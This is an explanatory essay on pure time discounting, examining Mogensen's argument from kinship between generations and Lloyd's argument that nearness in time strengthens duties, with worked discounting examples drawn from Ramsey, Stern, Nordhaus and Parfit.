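# Does partiality toward nearer generations justify discounting future people? The arguments of Andreas Mogensen and Harry Lloyd

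## Why most philosophers reject time discounting, and where the partiality argument came from (1928–2017)

Time discounting is the practice of giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. Governments use it to compare the cost of building a dam or cutting carbon emissions with benefits that arrive decades later. Some reasons for it are fairly uncontroversial, such as the possibility that future people will be richer or that the benefit will never arrive. Pure time preference is a further discount that gives a person's welfare less weight merely because it comes later, even if that person is certain to exist and will be no better off than people today. Economists write the yearly rate of this extra discount as δ (delta).

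Most moral philosophers think δ should be zero. A few economists and philosophers have defended a positive δ by arguing that people may favour those close to them, as parents favour their children, and that nearer generations are closer to us than distant ones. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen traces this closeness to kinship between generations, and Harry Lloyd traces it to nearness in time itself. Their arguments matter for longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future should be a main guide to what we do now. Longtermists point to the enormous number of people who may live in later millennia, but a positive δ can reduce the weight of their welfare to almost nothing.

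### The Ramsey formula

The social discount rate is the lowest riskless return at which it is worth giving up consumption today for consumption later. At a rate of 4% a year, £1 of benefit a century from now is worth about 2p today. The standard formula for the rate comes from a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people grow richer. If η = 1, an extra pound does ten times as much good for someone with a tenth of the income, and if η = 2, it does a hundred times as much. The term ηg discounts future people's consumption because economists expect them to be richer than we are, whereas δ discounts their welfare itself.

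Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate, shows where the formula comes from. Economists imagine a planner who tries to maximise a "social welfare function", in its simplest form

V = Σ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t))

where N(t) is the number of people alive at time t, u(c(t)) is the welfare each of them gets from consumption, and Δ(t) is the discount factor, the weight on welfare at that time with the present set at 1. δ is the rate at which Δ(t) falls. An investment raises V only if its return is higher than δ + ηg.

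Economists often include a third thing in δ, the risk that nobody will be there to benefit. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government under the economist Nicholas Stern, set δ at 0.1% a year to cover the chance that some outside event wipes out humanity. That comes to slightly under 10% a century. Apart from this risk, Stern's rate of pure time preference was zero. The size of the risk is very uncertain. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, mention the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave our civilisation even odds of surviving the century. On Stern's method, those odds would give a δ of about 0.7%, still without giving anyone's welfare less weight because of when they live.

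William Nordhaus, the American climate economist, used a δ of 1.5%. He did not offer a moral argument for caring less about later people. Nordhaus, in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), objected that Stern's call for drastic early action depended on a near-zero rate and would not survive assumptions that match market interest rates. The two values of δ look close together until they compound. After t years the discount factor is 1/(1 + δ)^t:

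| Years from now | Weight on welfare at δ = 1.5% | Weight on welfare at δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 500 | about 1/1,710 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | about 1/3,000,000 | 0.37 |

(For Nordhaus's 2008 book Greaves lists a δ of 1%, at which welfare 500 years away would keep about 1/145 of its weight.)

δ was not the whole quarrel. In the figures that Greaves collects, Stern's overall rate is 1.4% (0.1 + 1 × 1.3) and Nordhaus's is 5% (1 + 2 × 2), so three quarters of the gap comes from the growth term. But ηg disappears if growth ever stops, while a constant δ goes on compounding. For anyone interested in the next thousand years rather than the next fifty, δ is the parameter to worry about.

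Nordhaus thought a near-zero time discount rate had absurd results of its own. In an example the Cato Institute quotes, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. On the Stern Review's assumptions, it would be worth paying 15% of the world's consumption today, roughly $7 trillion, to remove it, because the small yearly loss never ends and its weight hardly falls over time.

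### The case for a zero rate

Ramsey's formula has a place for δ, yet Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, collects similar verdicts from other economists, including Roy Harrod's description of pure time preference as "a polite expression for rapacity". (Arrow also caught Ramsey in a less strict mood, telling friends at Cambridge that the eventual death of everything had a present value of almost nothing at compound interest.)

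In *Climate change, intergenerational equity and the social discount rate* (2014), the political philosopher Simon Caney makes a simple moral argument against pure time discounting, which he treats separately from discounting for growth. He asks whether the time at which people live could affect what they are entitled to. He argues that living in 2300 does not make anyone more or less deserving, or make their needs less pressing, and concludes that nobody's moral status depends on when they live.

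Some philosophers who oppose discounting for pure time preference also reject utilitarianism, including Caney and John Rawls. Rawls, the most prominent critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, saw "no grounds for discounting future well-being" on that basis. Their views make it hard to sustain Nordhaus's claim that Stern's impartiality came from the British utilitarian tradition.

Greaves reports another argument, from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and everybody else would fare the same either way. The later life seems plainly the better outcome, since it is better for Sarah and worse for nobody. But with a positive δ, the planner may have to rank it lower.

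In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, a 2019 working paper that *Philosophical Studies* published in 2022, Mogensen grants the claim about moral status but denies that a zero δ follows from it. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he does not think that other people have a lower moral status than hers, or expect everyone else to put her welfare first. If he can still give her interests extra weight, then unequal weight does not require unequal status, and Caney's argument is invalid as it stands.

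The example relies on a distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. An agent-neutral reason applies to everyone, such as the reason every passer-by has to help a stranger in pain. An agent-relative reason depends on who the agent is. A mother has a reason to favour her own daughter that her neighbours lack, though the girl matters no more than their children do. Caney's premises rule out agent-neutral reasons for caring less about later people. To conclude that δ = 0, he would also have to show that people now alive have no agent-relative reasons to favour those who come sooner.

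This is a real gap, but Mogensen's example of his marriage doesn't fill it, because his wife is his contemporary. A defender of positive δ still has to find a relationship that people now alive have with the next generation and that weakens with each later generation. The defender can accept that future people have equal standing. This helps because Floris (2026) finds that philosophers usually assume equal standing and have seldom asked what grounds it.

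### What the economists had already suggested

The idea that partiality might provide a reason to discount came from economists. Thomas Schelling raised it in 1995 while attacking the usual case for δ. He argued that time preference ordinarily means impatience about one's own consumption, whereas people who pay to cut emissions are giving to others, not postponing their own consumption. He repeated the point in *Intergenerational and International Discounting* (2000), likening such spending to foreign aid. Yet he allowed that time could measure distance, so that people might prefer beneficiaries closer to them in time much as they prefer those closer geographically. He was describing how donors feel, which leaves open whether they are entitled to feel that way.

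Kenneth Arrow took up the moral question in a lecture that December. He grants that morality seems to require equal treatment of all generations, but he borrows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that people need not comply fully with impersonal demands, because they also have obligations to themselves. In Arrow's model each agent is a whole generation, which maximises its own welfare plus the welfare of all later generations at some lower weight. His other ground for a positive δ is that strict impartiality would require the present generation to save far too much.

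Arrow's present generation gives the same lower weight to all later generations, so it does not favour its grandchildren over people in the year 3000. He thought this matched a survey by Maureen Cropper and colleagues, whose respondents gave benefits a hundred years away only slightly more weight than benefits two hundred years away. His argument therefore supports a single drop in weight after the present generation, whereas δ in the Ramsey formula lowers the weight further every year. Tarsney (2017) raises a similar point as an objection in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* He argues that if it is wrong to burden a government's constituents heavily for the sake of outsiders, this justifies at most a flat discount on all outsiders, whenever they live.

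Beckerman and Hepburn came closer to a graded discount. They begin with David Hume, who wrote that a man "loves his children better than his nephews, his nephews better than his cousins", and thought that people commonly rank their duties in the same order. The Stern Review had appealed to readers' attachment to their children and grandchildren to argue against discounting. Beckerman and Hepburn reply that people with this attachment also care less about everyone outside the family, and that it is "not necessarily unethical" to put decreasing weight on increasingly distant descendants.

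Beckerman and Hepburn also sketch the shape of such a discount. Each person gives the next generation somewhat less weight than their own, the generation after that less again, and all remaining generations a very small but constant weight. These drops in weight would fall at different dates for people of different ages, so adding up everyone's weights would produce a smooth curve. Beckerman and Hepburn call this curve exponential and add that it may flatten out before it reaches zero. These descriptions are inconsistent, because an exponential curve with a constant positive rate falls towards zero without levelling off.

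They admitted that loyalty to one's own group has led to racism and tribalism, and that a fact about human feeling does not by itself settle what is right, but they complained that Stern had not considered the view at all. Stern replied in 2008 that he had heard only one ethical argument for a positive δ with "some traction", namely that people have stronger fellow feeling for family or clan than for those more distant. He set it aside because he thought that, although such feelings may have helped groups to survive, this has little relevance when the survival of the whole planet is at issue. Mogensen took his paper's title from Stern's remark. He could find only one sustained discussion of the argument by a moral philosopher, a hostile passage of less than a page that Derek Parfit published in 1984.

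A technical worry may explain some of this neglect. Philosophers had tended to read the economists' function V as a measure of how good a course of history is from no particular point of view, which leaves no room for anyone's special ties. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, argues that this reading attributes to economists a commitment they need not accept. As Mogensen explains, they kept Ramsey's mathematics but did not have to keep his utilitarianism. They can treat V as a ranking of what the present generation should choose, with its ties to others already taken into account.

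According to Greaves, critics of this move would rather keep V impartial and add a separate principle that permits people to favour their own. Present people could then decline a sacrifice while admitting that it would have done more good, whereas a discounted V would assign the sacrifice itself a lower value. Kelleher concludes only that pure time preference might be defensible in certain circumstances, and he closes with a further argument that, if sound, would be decisive against economists' current use of it.

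### Rankings that reverse

Arrow saw a difficulty with partial weights that has remained a problem for the argument ever since. If the present generation may favour those near to it, so may the generation of 2100, which is near to different people. The weights therefore depend on which generation is doing the weighing. This can easily violate dynamic consistency, which requires that a ranking of plans not reverse merely because time has passed.

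In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz worked out the condition for a ranking of plans to stay the same as time passes. Suppose that the weight on welfare depends only on how far in the future it is. As two dates twenty years apart get closer to the present, the ranking is sure to stay the same only if the ratio between their weights does too. The weight must therefore fall by the same proportion every year, which means a constant δ.

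If the discount rate falls over time, a government's plans can be reversed even when nothing new is learned. Suppose the discount factor after t years is 0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.05t), which falls from 1 towards 0.2. A government can save 100 people now or 150 people in twenty years. The 100 count in full, while the 150 have a weight of 0.494 each, or 74 in all, so the government saves the 100. If both dates were eighty years later, the 100 would have a weight of 0.215 each, or 21.5 in all, and the 150 would have a weight of 0.205 each, or 30.8 in all. Today's government would therefore plan to save the 150. Eighty years later its successor, using the same curve and with no new information, would abandon that plan and save the 100.

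With a constant discount rate δ of 1.5%, 150 people saved twenty years later always count for as much as 111 saved at the earlier date, so the larger group outweighs the smaller one however distant both dates are. If δ is above roughly 2%, the smaller group always outweighs the larger one.

Hume described the reversal in himself, in a passage that Tarsney quotes. He would resolve a year ahead to choose the greater good, then feel a new inclination towards the lesser one as the time approached. He regarded this as an infirmity and wanted to be free of it.

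Even a constant discount rate can leave a person's preferences at different times in conflict. Greaves imagines Ben, who discounts his future enjoyment by 60% a day but gives past and present enjoyment equal weight. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he wishes he had waited, and he could have predicted this on Monday. Greaves considers such foreseeable regret arguably less serious than foreseeable backtracking, where someone makes a plan knowing that they will later try to undo it.

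In Arrow's model, each generation wants all its successors to share equally, but each successor favours itself when its turn comes and so departs from the earlier plan. Arrow therefore treats saving as a game rather than a single plan, with each generation allowing for what the next will do with its inheritance. Under some simplifying assumptions about welfare and investment, the outcome is the path that a constant positive discount rate would produce, although no generation in the game discounts at a constant rate.

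## Mogensen's argument from kinship between generations (2019–2022)

Mogensen calls his view discounting for kinship: each later generation gets less weight because it is less closely related to us. In *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?* he builds it out of ordinary beliefs about families:

1. The people born into the next generation are our children, or the nephews and nieces of those of us who have no children.
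2. Common-sense morality permits each of us to favour our own children strongly, and perhaps requires it.
3. It also permits us to favour our grandchildren, though less strongly.
4. Relatedness goes on declining with each further generation, and the partiality it justifies declines too.
5. So we may give each generation's welfare less weight than that of the generation before.

In Mogensen's argument, time matters only as a stand-in for relatedness, because people born later will generally be more distant relatives. The match is imperfect. A man who starts a second family at sixty may have a granddaughter older than his youngest son, and on the kinship view he may favour the son even though the son was born later.

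Kinship need not be biological. Mogensen uses the word as anthropologists do, for whatever relationship between family members gives them reason to favour one another. Philosophers disagree about whether shared biology is an important part of that relationship, and he takes no side. But the answer affects how the discount changes over time. Genetic relatedness halves with each generation. If kinship instead depends on having raised someone or shared a home with them, the tie is strong for children, weaker for grandchildren and absent for great-great-grandchildren whom we never meet, so most of the discount would fall within a century.

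Mogensen's confidence in the argument has varied. In a June 2019 talk, *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta*, he said he had come neither to praise this kind of discounting nor to bury it. In the October 2019 working paper, he argues outright that it is justifiable. In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?*, he is more tentative again and proposes to consider the view's "plausibility". He also gives climate change as an example of the decisions the view suits. The abstract otherwise lists the same steps as the working paper, which is the source for the details below.

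### Parfit's two objections

Parfit (1984) had already considered the idea in Appendix F of *Reasons and Persons*, as the last of six arguments for a "social discount rate". He accepted much of it, agreeing that we ought to give special weight to our children's welfare and that we might say the same, to a reduced degree, about their children. He also noted that closeness of kinship must roughly correspond to closeness in time, since our grandchildren cannot all be born before all our children. But he denied that this could support the standard rates economists applied, such as 5% or 10% a year.

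One of Parfit's objections concerns grave harms. Suppose the US government resumes nuclear tests in the atmosphere and predicts that the fallout will kill several people. The government may generally put its own citizens first, but Parfit did not think this allowed it to move the tests to the Indian Ocean, where they would kill foreigners instead. He concluded that special ties make no moral difference to harms of this kind, and that we should take the same view of harms we impose on our remote successors.

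Mogensen finds this hard to believe. In a well-known thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many philosophers think the bystander may divert it. If the one person is the bystander's own child, the reasons against doing so seem much stronger, and the philosopher Frances Kamm thinks it would be wrong. (Mogensen also points out that Dante reserved a special place in Hell for people who kill their relatives.)

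The trolley case counts against Parfit's general claim, but it is not quite parallel to his example. The bystander refuses to kill a relative, whereas Parfit's government kills strangers to spare its own people. Someone could hold that family ties strengthen the reasons against killing relatives without changing the reasons against killing anyone else. A closer test would be a trolley heading for the bystander's child, with a stranger on the side track. It is far from obvious that the parent may divert the trolley. Discounting for kinship therefore seems better supported for benefits we might provide than for deaths we might cause.

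Mogensen's other reply uses the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy. Suppose a lax climate policy leaves a woman in 2400 with a hard life that is still worth living. Under a stricter policy she would never have existed. On some accounts, the lax policy has not harmed her because it has not made her worse off, so a special rule against inflicting harm does not apply. Mogensen's point is that an exemption for harms may cover very little of what we do to people centuries away, though he is not suggesting that her suffering is unimportant.

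Parfit's second objection is that the discount should have a limit. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody. That extra concern can shrink to nothing, but the ordinary concern remains, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. A constant δ eventually breaks this rule because it keeps pushing the weight towards zero. Parfit had made the point a year earlier in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* by asking whether effects on the fifteenth generation should really concern us more than effects on the sixteenth.

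To see what the rule does to δ, suppose that a stranger has a weight of 1 and one's own child a weight of 100, and that the extra 99 halves with each generation. If generations are 30 years apart, the weights run as follows:

| Generation | Weight (stranger = 1) | Yearly rate of decline to the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (children) | 100 | 2.3% |
| 2 (grandchildren) | 50.5 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 7.2 | 1.9% |
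| 10 | 1.2 | 0.3% |
| 15 | 1.006 | 0.01% |

For the first century or so, this looks like an ordinary discount rate, somewhat higher than Nordhaus's 1.5%. By the tenth generation the rate is almost zero, because descendants by then get hardly any more weight than strangers. If the rate had stayed at 2.3%, a descendant in the eighth generation would have a weight of about 0.84, less than a stranger's.

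Mogensen agrees that δ must fall towards zero, but he does not see this as a defect. Critics usually object that a falling rate violates dynamic consistency, and the philosopher John Broome has argued that such policymaking is incompatible with rational agency. Mogensen replies that inconsistency is a fault only within a reasonably unified outlook. If one person believes a claim and another denies it, their disagreement makes neither irrational. The people of 2100 will be different people with different children, so we should expect them to rank some plans differently from us.

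This seems right as a point about rationality. But a government still has a practical problem if it is about to pay for a two-hundred-year project and can predict that its successors will abandon it halfway. Whether or not anyone is being irrational, it would have to plan around its successors' choices, as the generations do in Arrow's model.

### Where strangers limit the discount

After answering Parfit, Mogensen raises three difficulties of his own. The first is that the rule about strangers excludes discounts that might otherwise look modest. Nordhaus's constant 1.5% gives people 500 years from now a weight of 1/1,710, and we might ask whether even a δ that fell over time could reasonably give them that weight. If those descendants may not count for less than living strangers, anyone who accepts this weight must also think that a benefit to one of us matters as much as the same benefit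 to each of 1,710 strangers alive today. Mogensen considers this "an excessive degree of clan loyalty" and suggests that the discount factor should never fall below 1/500. The comparison is useful because most people have firmer intuitions about living strangers than about people in the year 2500.

Kinship also gives us no reason to discount future people relative to present people when we are related to neither. This is awkward for climate policy, because most of the harm from climate change will fall on developing countries, while rich countries have the strongest obligations to prevent it. A Norwegian taxpayer may wonder whether to pay for emission cuts that will help Malawians in the next century or for clinics that will help Malawians now. She is usually no more closely related to one group than to the other, so her δ should be zero for this choice. To show how much can depend on such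 choices, Mogensen cites a 2001 calculation by Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish critic of climate policy. Lomborg estimated that what rich countries would spend to comply with the Kyoto Protocol, an early climate treaty, could have paid for basic health care, education, water and sanitation for everyone in the developing world.

Finally, each person's weights follow their own family tree, so the rate δ for discounting future generations depends on who is discounting and whose welfare they are comparing, whereas the economists' models assume one rate for everyone.

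### Global collectivism

Mogensen responds by asking whose decision the economists are modelling. Stern wrote about choices facing "the world community now". Nordhaus mocked him for adopting the viewpoint of a world planner, yet used his own model to calculate a global carbon price. If the agent in these models is everyone now alive, the relevant ties are those between this whole generation and later ones. Mogensen calls this idea global collectivism. He claims that everyone together can have reasons of partiality that no individual has alone.

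He illustrates this with a rescue. Hiroko's son Kasei, Nadezhda's daughter Nikki, and Zoya, a stranger to all of them, are drowning. Neither parent can save anybody alone, but together they can save exactly two people. Each parent wants their own child saved and has no reason to prefer the other parent's child to Zoya as the second survivor. Yet it seems clear that the two parents together have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki. In the same way, Mogensen suggests, the world community has reason to give special weight to the next generation as a whole, because its members are our children, and less to each generation after that.

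This removes two of his three difficulties. Each future generation can have a single discount factor, since one agent is now doing the discounting. And the Malawians of the next century are no longer unrelated to that agent, because every future human being will descend from somebody alive today. But this removes the difficulty about unrelated people only for decisions that humanity takes as a whole, and the Norwegian taxpayer deciding where to send her own money still faces it.

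Mogensen argues that the rule about strangers still limits the discount as tightly as before, even if the world community includes everyone. There would then be no living strangers, so any discount, however steep, would satisfy the rule if it covered only actual people. Mogensen credits the philosopher Alex Dietz with showing him why it should also cover possible strangers. We might have discovered human beings on other planets. They would be strangers to the whole world community, and presumably we could not treat one of ourselves as worth 1,710 of them. It is an accident that no such people exist, and this accident should not change how much weight our descendants get. Riedener gives a similar example in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a critique of longtermism. He imagines that half of humanity descends from aliens, indistinguishable from humans, who settled here long ago. The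 other half would still owe the aliens' descendants considerable concern.

Mogensen admits that global collectivism is only a sketch. He does not settle whether the world community consists of individual people, of states, or of the countries that signed the UN climate convention, or whether it is an agent. Many philosophers think a group agent needs a shared procedure for making decisions. The signatories have one in their annual conference, but all living humans as a group do not. Alternatively, there may be no need for an agent, and the reasons may belong to people jointly, much as the students in a class are jointly twelve though no single student is.

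These choices affect his reply to Parfit, in which he excused societies from dynamic consistency because different people make them up at different times. This excuse suits the collection of everyone now alive, whose members will all have been replaced in little more than a century. But a treaty body with standing procedures lasts much longer and is expected to honour its past commitments. A group that more plausibly counts as an agent may therefore be harder to excuse for reversing its own plans.

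He also leaves open how parents' reasons become the group's reasons. The group cannot simply take on the parents' reasons, because Hiroko's reason is that she is Kasei's mother, which is not true of any group.

Suppose, in the halving example, that the group's special concern for a future person is just the sum of its members' special concern. A child has two parents, each with 99 units of extra concern, for a total of 198. A grandchild has four grandparents with 49.5 units each, which is again 198. In the tenth generation there are 1,024 lines of descent at about 0.19 units each, and the total is still 198. The number of ties doubles with each generation while the strength of each tie halves, so the group has no reason to prefer its children to its remote descendants, and the discount disappears. To avoid this, Mogensen needs either personal partiality that falls by more than half in each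 generation or a way of combining it on which a thousand weak ties count for less than two strong ones. Either is possible, but the case of the drowning children cannot show which is right, because Zoya is related to neither rescuer.

Humanity's collective reasons would also have to affect what individuals ought to do. If humanity as a whole has most reason to favour the next generation, it does not obviously follow that any particular voter or government should do the same. Mogensen raises the possibility that the group's reasons make no difference to what its members ought to do.

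Riedener is sceptical of the whole approach, though he mentions his doubts mainly to set them aside. He suggests that kinship may not matter morally, and that it may make no sense to speak of entire generations as related to each other. He sees why Mogensen needs whole generations, because it is unclear whether a random person ten thousand years from now is any less closely related to a given individual than a random person today. He also wonders whether the collective perspective has much bearing on what longtermists want people to do.

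### Permitted and required partiality

Morality might permit us to favour nearer generations or require us to. Lange (2022) treats these possibilities separately in a survey of the ethics of partiality, and so does Mogensen. He thinks we may put our own welfare ahead of our descendants' but never have to. There is nothing strange, for instance, about parents who care more about their children than about themselves.

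For choices among descendants, Mogensen infers that some discounting of distant descendants may be obligatory and that a much larger amount is optional. He reasons from the case of a parent who can buy their child an expensive present, or buy a cheap one that would leave the child reasonably happy and give the difference to an effective charity for children in extreme poverty. Common-sense morality permits either choice. We might criticise a parent who gave their own child no extra weight at all, but no parent has to buy the expensive present.

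This makes the discount fit awkwardly into the Ramsey formula, which needs a single value of δ. If any value within a wide range is permissible, one planner could pick a high value and another a low one without either making a mistake. This gives some support to the critics Greaves describes, who would treat partiality as a separate permission.

The example also seems to conflict with Mogensen's remark about clan loyalty. He says that a parent who buys the luxury may be giving their child hundreds or thousands of times the weight of an unrelated child in a poor country, and that common sense permits this. But he used a ratio of 1,710 to one as an example of going too far. Perhaps the luxury example shows only that parents need not give away everything they could. That would limit how much they must sacrifice, but it would show little about how much a stranger's welfare counts. If the example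 does show how much extra weight parents may give their own child, the rule about strangers allows a steeper discount than he supposes.

Kinship may not be the only relationship that fades with time. Mogensen draws on the philosopher Niko Kolodny's idea that people who share a history or a predicament can have reason to favour one another even if they have never met, as soldiers who fought in the same war might. People alive now have lived through the Great Recession, the Syrian civil war and Brexit, and later generations will find our world more and more foreign. Mogensen grants that this might create some solidarity among contemporaries, but he thinks the tie is far too weak to affect which investments society should make. In common-sense morality, family ties are extraordinarily important, while having been alive in the same decades as several billion other people has no comparable importance.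 He conjectures that any other relationship would also be too weak, though this is the only alternative to kinship he examines.

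## Lloyd's argument that nearness in time itself strengthens duties (2021)

*Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) begins with a case called Bunker, which involves a choice between two groups of strangers. A woman will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker that houses two missile launchers. One missile will fire in five days and kill all 5,000 people in Town One. The other will fire in seventy years and kill all 6,000 people who will then live in Town Two. She can deactivate either missile, but not both. Many of the people Lloyd has discussed the case with think she should save Town One.

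Agreeing with them requires very little discounting. Town Two has a fifth more people, an advantage that a δ of about 0.26% a year cancels over seventy years. At Nordhaus's 1.5%, the woman should save Town One even if Town Two had 14,000 inhabitants. So the common answer to Bunker supports some discount, but not necessarily a steep one.

It may not even support that. If there is more than a one in six chance that something else will stop the second missile or empty the town before it fires, the woman can expect to save more lives by protecting Town One, even without any pure time preference. Lloyd rules such chances out, but people may find it hard to ignore them over seventy years. Also, the residents of Town One are already alive, while most future residents of Town Two are not, and some people think we owe more to those who already exist. A cleaner test would put both attacks beyond the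 lifetime of anyone now living, say 150 and 220 years away. On Lloyd's view, the people in the earlier attack would still have a somewhat stronger claim.

Lloyd's view, which he calls Robust Temporalism, holds that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save. He measures nearness from the moment of choice to when people will be harmed or helped. In Mogensen's discounting for kinship, time is only a stand-in for relatedness, so a woman unrelated to anyone in either town has no kinship reason to prefer one over the other. On Lloyd's view, she has a reason to prefer Town One just because its people are in danger sooner.

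Under Robust Temporalism, Lloyd also thinks we are sometimes required, not just permitted, to save a smaller group over a larger, more distant one. If Bunker is such a case, a woman who saves the 6,000 because there are more of them acts wrongly.

### What people think about future lives

Opponents of discounting can point to a survey that the decision researcher Shane Frederick published in 2003. Caney cites its first two results below as evidence that most people do not discount future lives. Lloyd adds the other two:

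| Frederick's question | Result | Implied δ, if nothing else affected the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is a death from pollution next year worse than one in 100 years? | 64% called them equally bad | Zero |
| Save 300 people in this generation, or 100 in each of three generations? | 80% preferred the even spread | Zero or below |
| How many lives saved in 100 years would match 100 saved this year? | The median answer was 324 | About 1.2% a year |
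| Save 100 people now and 50 in 25 years, or 55 now and 105 in 25 years? | 54% preferred the first, which saves ten fewer | At least 0.8% a year |

Lloyd argues that the first result is compatible with his view because the question was about how bad the deaths are, whereas Robust Temporalism is about what we ought to do. A father can think that the death of another man's child would be just as bad as the death of his own, and still have a stronger duty to protect his own.

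On the second result, Lloyd replies that people can care about equality between generations as well as nearness in time. They would have to care about it quite a lot, because if generations are thirty years apart and δ is 1.2%, the even spread is worth about as much as saving 219 people now, and equality would have to make up the difference between 219 and 300.

He also suggests that the last result is more striking because the less popular programme was more equal. But the numbers saved at the two dates differ by fifty in both programmes, so it was hardly more equal.

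Frederick himself doubted that the results in favour of discounting were robust. Merely asking people to choose between fewer lives now and more lives later may suggest to them that future lives ought to count for less. Respondents may also have doubted that a programme would deliver its benefits in a hundred years. Lloyd accepts that it would be irresponsible to draw firm conclusions from one study, but he thinks this one, on balance, favours the claim that discounting has wide intuitive support.

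Larger surveys leave the same uncertainty about motives. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed 3,000 households and found that respondents cared more about saving lives now than later. In *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues surveyed people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. But they raise the possibility that inaction on climate change comes from doubts about whether climate policies work. A person with such doubts might choose the nearer benefit while valuing future lives as much as present ones.

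Even if people have a pure time preference, it might be a mistake. Ramsey blamed it on weakness of the imagination, and the economist Arthur Pigou on a defective "telescopic faculty". Psychologists have found some support for these explanations in the choices people make about their own lives. People often imagine a future pleasure or pain as less intense than a present one, and they tend to picture their older selves vaguely, partly because they dislike thinking about ageing and death.

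Lloyd argues that these explanations don't apply to Bunker. The woman is not comparing her youthful self with an elderly one, and there is no obvious reason why 5,000 strangers should be easier to imagine than 6,000 others. Many people still want to save Town One even if we add, as he suggests, that technology and society will barely change in seventy years, so that the two towns are very similar. He also cites a survey in which people who were more impatient about their own affairs were less inclined to discount in public policy, and another that found no correlation between private impatience and support for four future-oriented policies.

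This is a good reply to Pigou's explanation, but it does not rule out every failure of imagination. Even if two towns are identical in every detail, a disaster in seventy years can still seem less real than one next week.

### Regions of moral concern

Lloyd suspects that many people who would save Town One would also agree with Caney, in the abstract, that a person's place in time is morally irrelevant. He therefore needs to explain why it might matter. Many philosophers believe that we have special obligations to our families, friends and fellow citizens, and Lloyd tries to show that people close together in time have a similar relationship.

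Lloyd starts from what he calls an agent's region of moral concern, meaning every place and time that the agent could still causally affect. Nobody can affect the past, and no influence can travel faster than light, so this region is what physicists call the agent's future light cone. Only events inside it can give the agent a duty to act on them. For example, none of us has a duty to prevent the Second World War, because it is too late.

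Suppose that a dam will burst in thirty years unless someone repairs it. The dam is in the region of the woman in the bunker, and it will still be in the regions of Town One's residents in five days. When the second missile fires, the flood will be forty years in the past, and the residents of Town Two will be unable to do anything about it. The same is true of almost everything else that happens in the next seventy years, a period for which the woman and the residents of Town One share responsibility.

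Lloyd suggests that this shared burden is a morally important relationship that strengthens the duty to help. The more two people's regions overlap, the stronger at least some of their duties to each other are, and the overlap shrinks as the time between them grows. Mogensen had judged the tie between people who have lived through the same events to be very weak. Lloyd's tie depends instead on events that people can still influence, whether or not they share a past.

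Lloyd claims only that his argument is plausible enough to put the burden of proof on critics who think nearness in time is irrelevant. He does not offer a full theory of which relationships create special obligations.

If nearness in time resembles friendship, it should also affect the duty not to cause harm. Most people think more lives must be saved to justify sacrificing a friend than a stranger. Lloyd reports that some people would discount harm even more steeply than aid. Suppose that today we may kill one stranger only if this saves at least a hundred others. Some people think an act that will kill a stranger in fifty years could be permissible if it saves ninety-nine others then. For them, the duty not to kill must weaken faster over time than the duty to save. Lloyd leaves the question open, but any discount on harm exposes him to Parfit's objection that special ties do not make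 it easier to justify killing strangers.

### Why distance in space makes no difference

The philosopher Gregory Kavka objected to time discounting by comparing time with space. He argued that when people live should not affect how much they deserve our help, since where they live does not. Lloyd replies that his own argument gives no reason to discount for distance in space when lives are at stake.

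Suppose a woman in Oslo can save either a neighbour or a man in Malawi, both of whom will otherwise die next Friday. Since she can save either, both are inside her region of moral concern. Starting now, she can affect anything that either of them could affect from next Friday onwards. Each of their regions therefore lies entirely within hers, so her overlap with each person is the whole of that person's region. The two regions begin at the same time and have the same shape and size, so she has exactly as much overlap with the man in Malawi as with her neighbour.

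Distance could matter for duties that Lloyd calls "spooky", which concern events that affect someone's interests without physically affecting the person. Some philosophers think, for example, that destroying an artist's work after her death makes her life go worse. If two artists are at work now, our region overlaps slightly more with the nearer artist's. But light reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds, so we would discount duties to an artist on the Moon less than duties to a next-door neighbour four seconds from now. Lloyd says that a Robust Temporalist can avoid this tiny spatial discount by denying that there are spooky duties, or by not discounting them for time.

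### Problems with the overlap

The geometry is enough to answer Kavka, but not to determine how fast duties should weaken over time. Lloyd admits that he cannot yet define "degree of overlap", because spacetime may have no limits.

One obvious definition is the share of the earlier person's region that the later person can also affect. To make this finite, suppose we count only the next H years. In three-dimensional space, ignoring the expansion of the universe, the size of a region is proportional to the fourth power of the time remaining. Someone who acts T years from now therefore has this share of our region:

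(1 − T/H)⁴

If H is a billion years, the residents of Town Two will share all but about three ten-millionths of the woman's region. If the strength of her duty were proportional to the overlap, she should save Town Two. She should save Town One only if we ignore everything more than about 1,600 years away. As we count more of the future, the difference between the towns shrinks towards zero. Lloyd could make duties much more sensitive to small differences in overlap, but he would then be choosing the discount rate himself rather than deriving it from the geometry.

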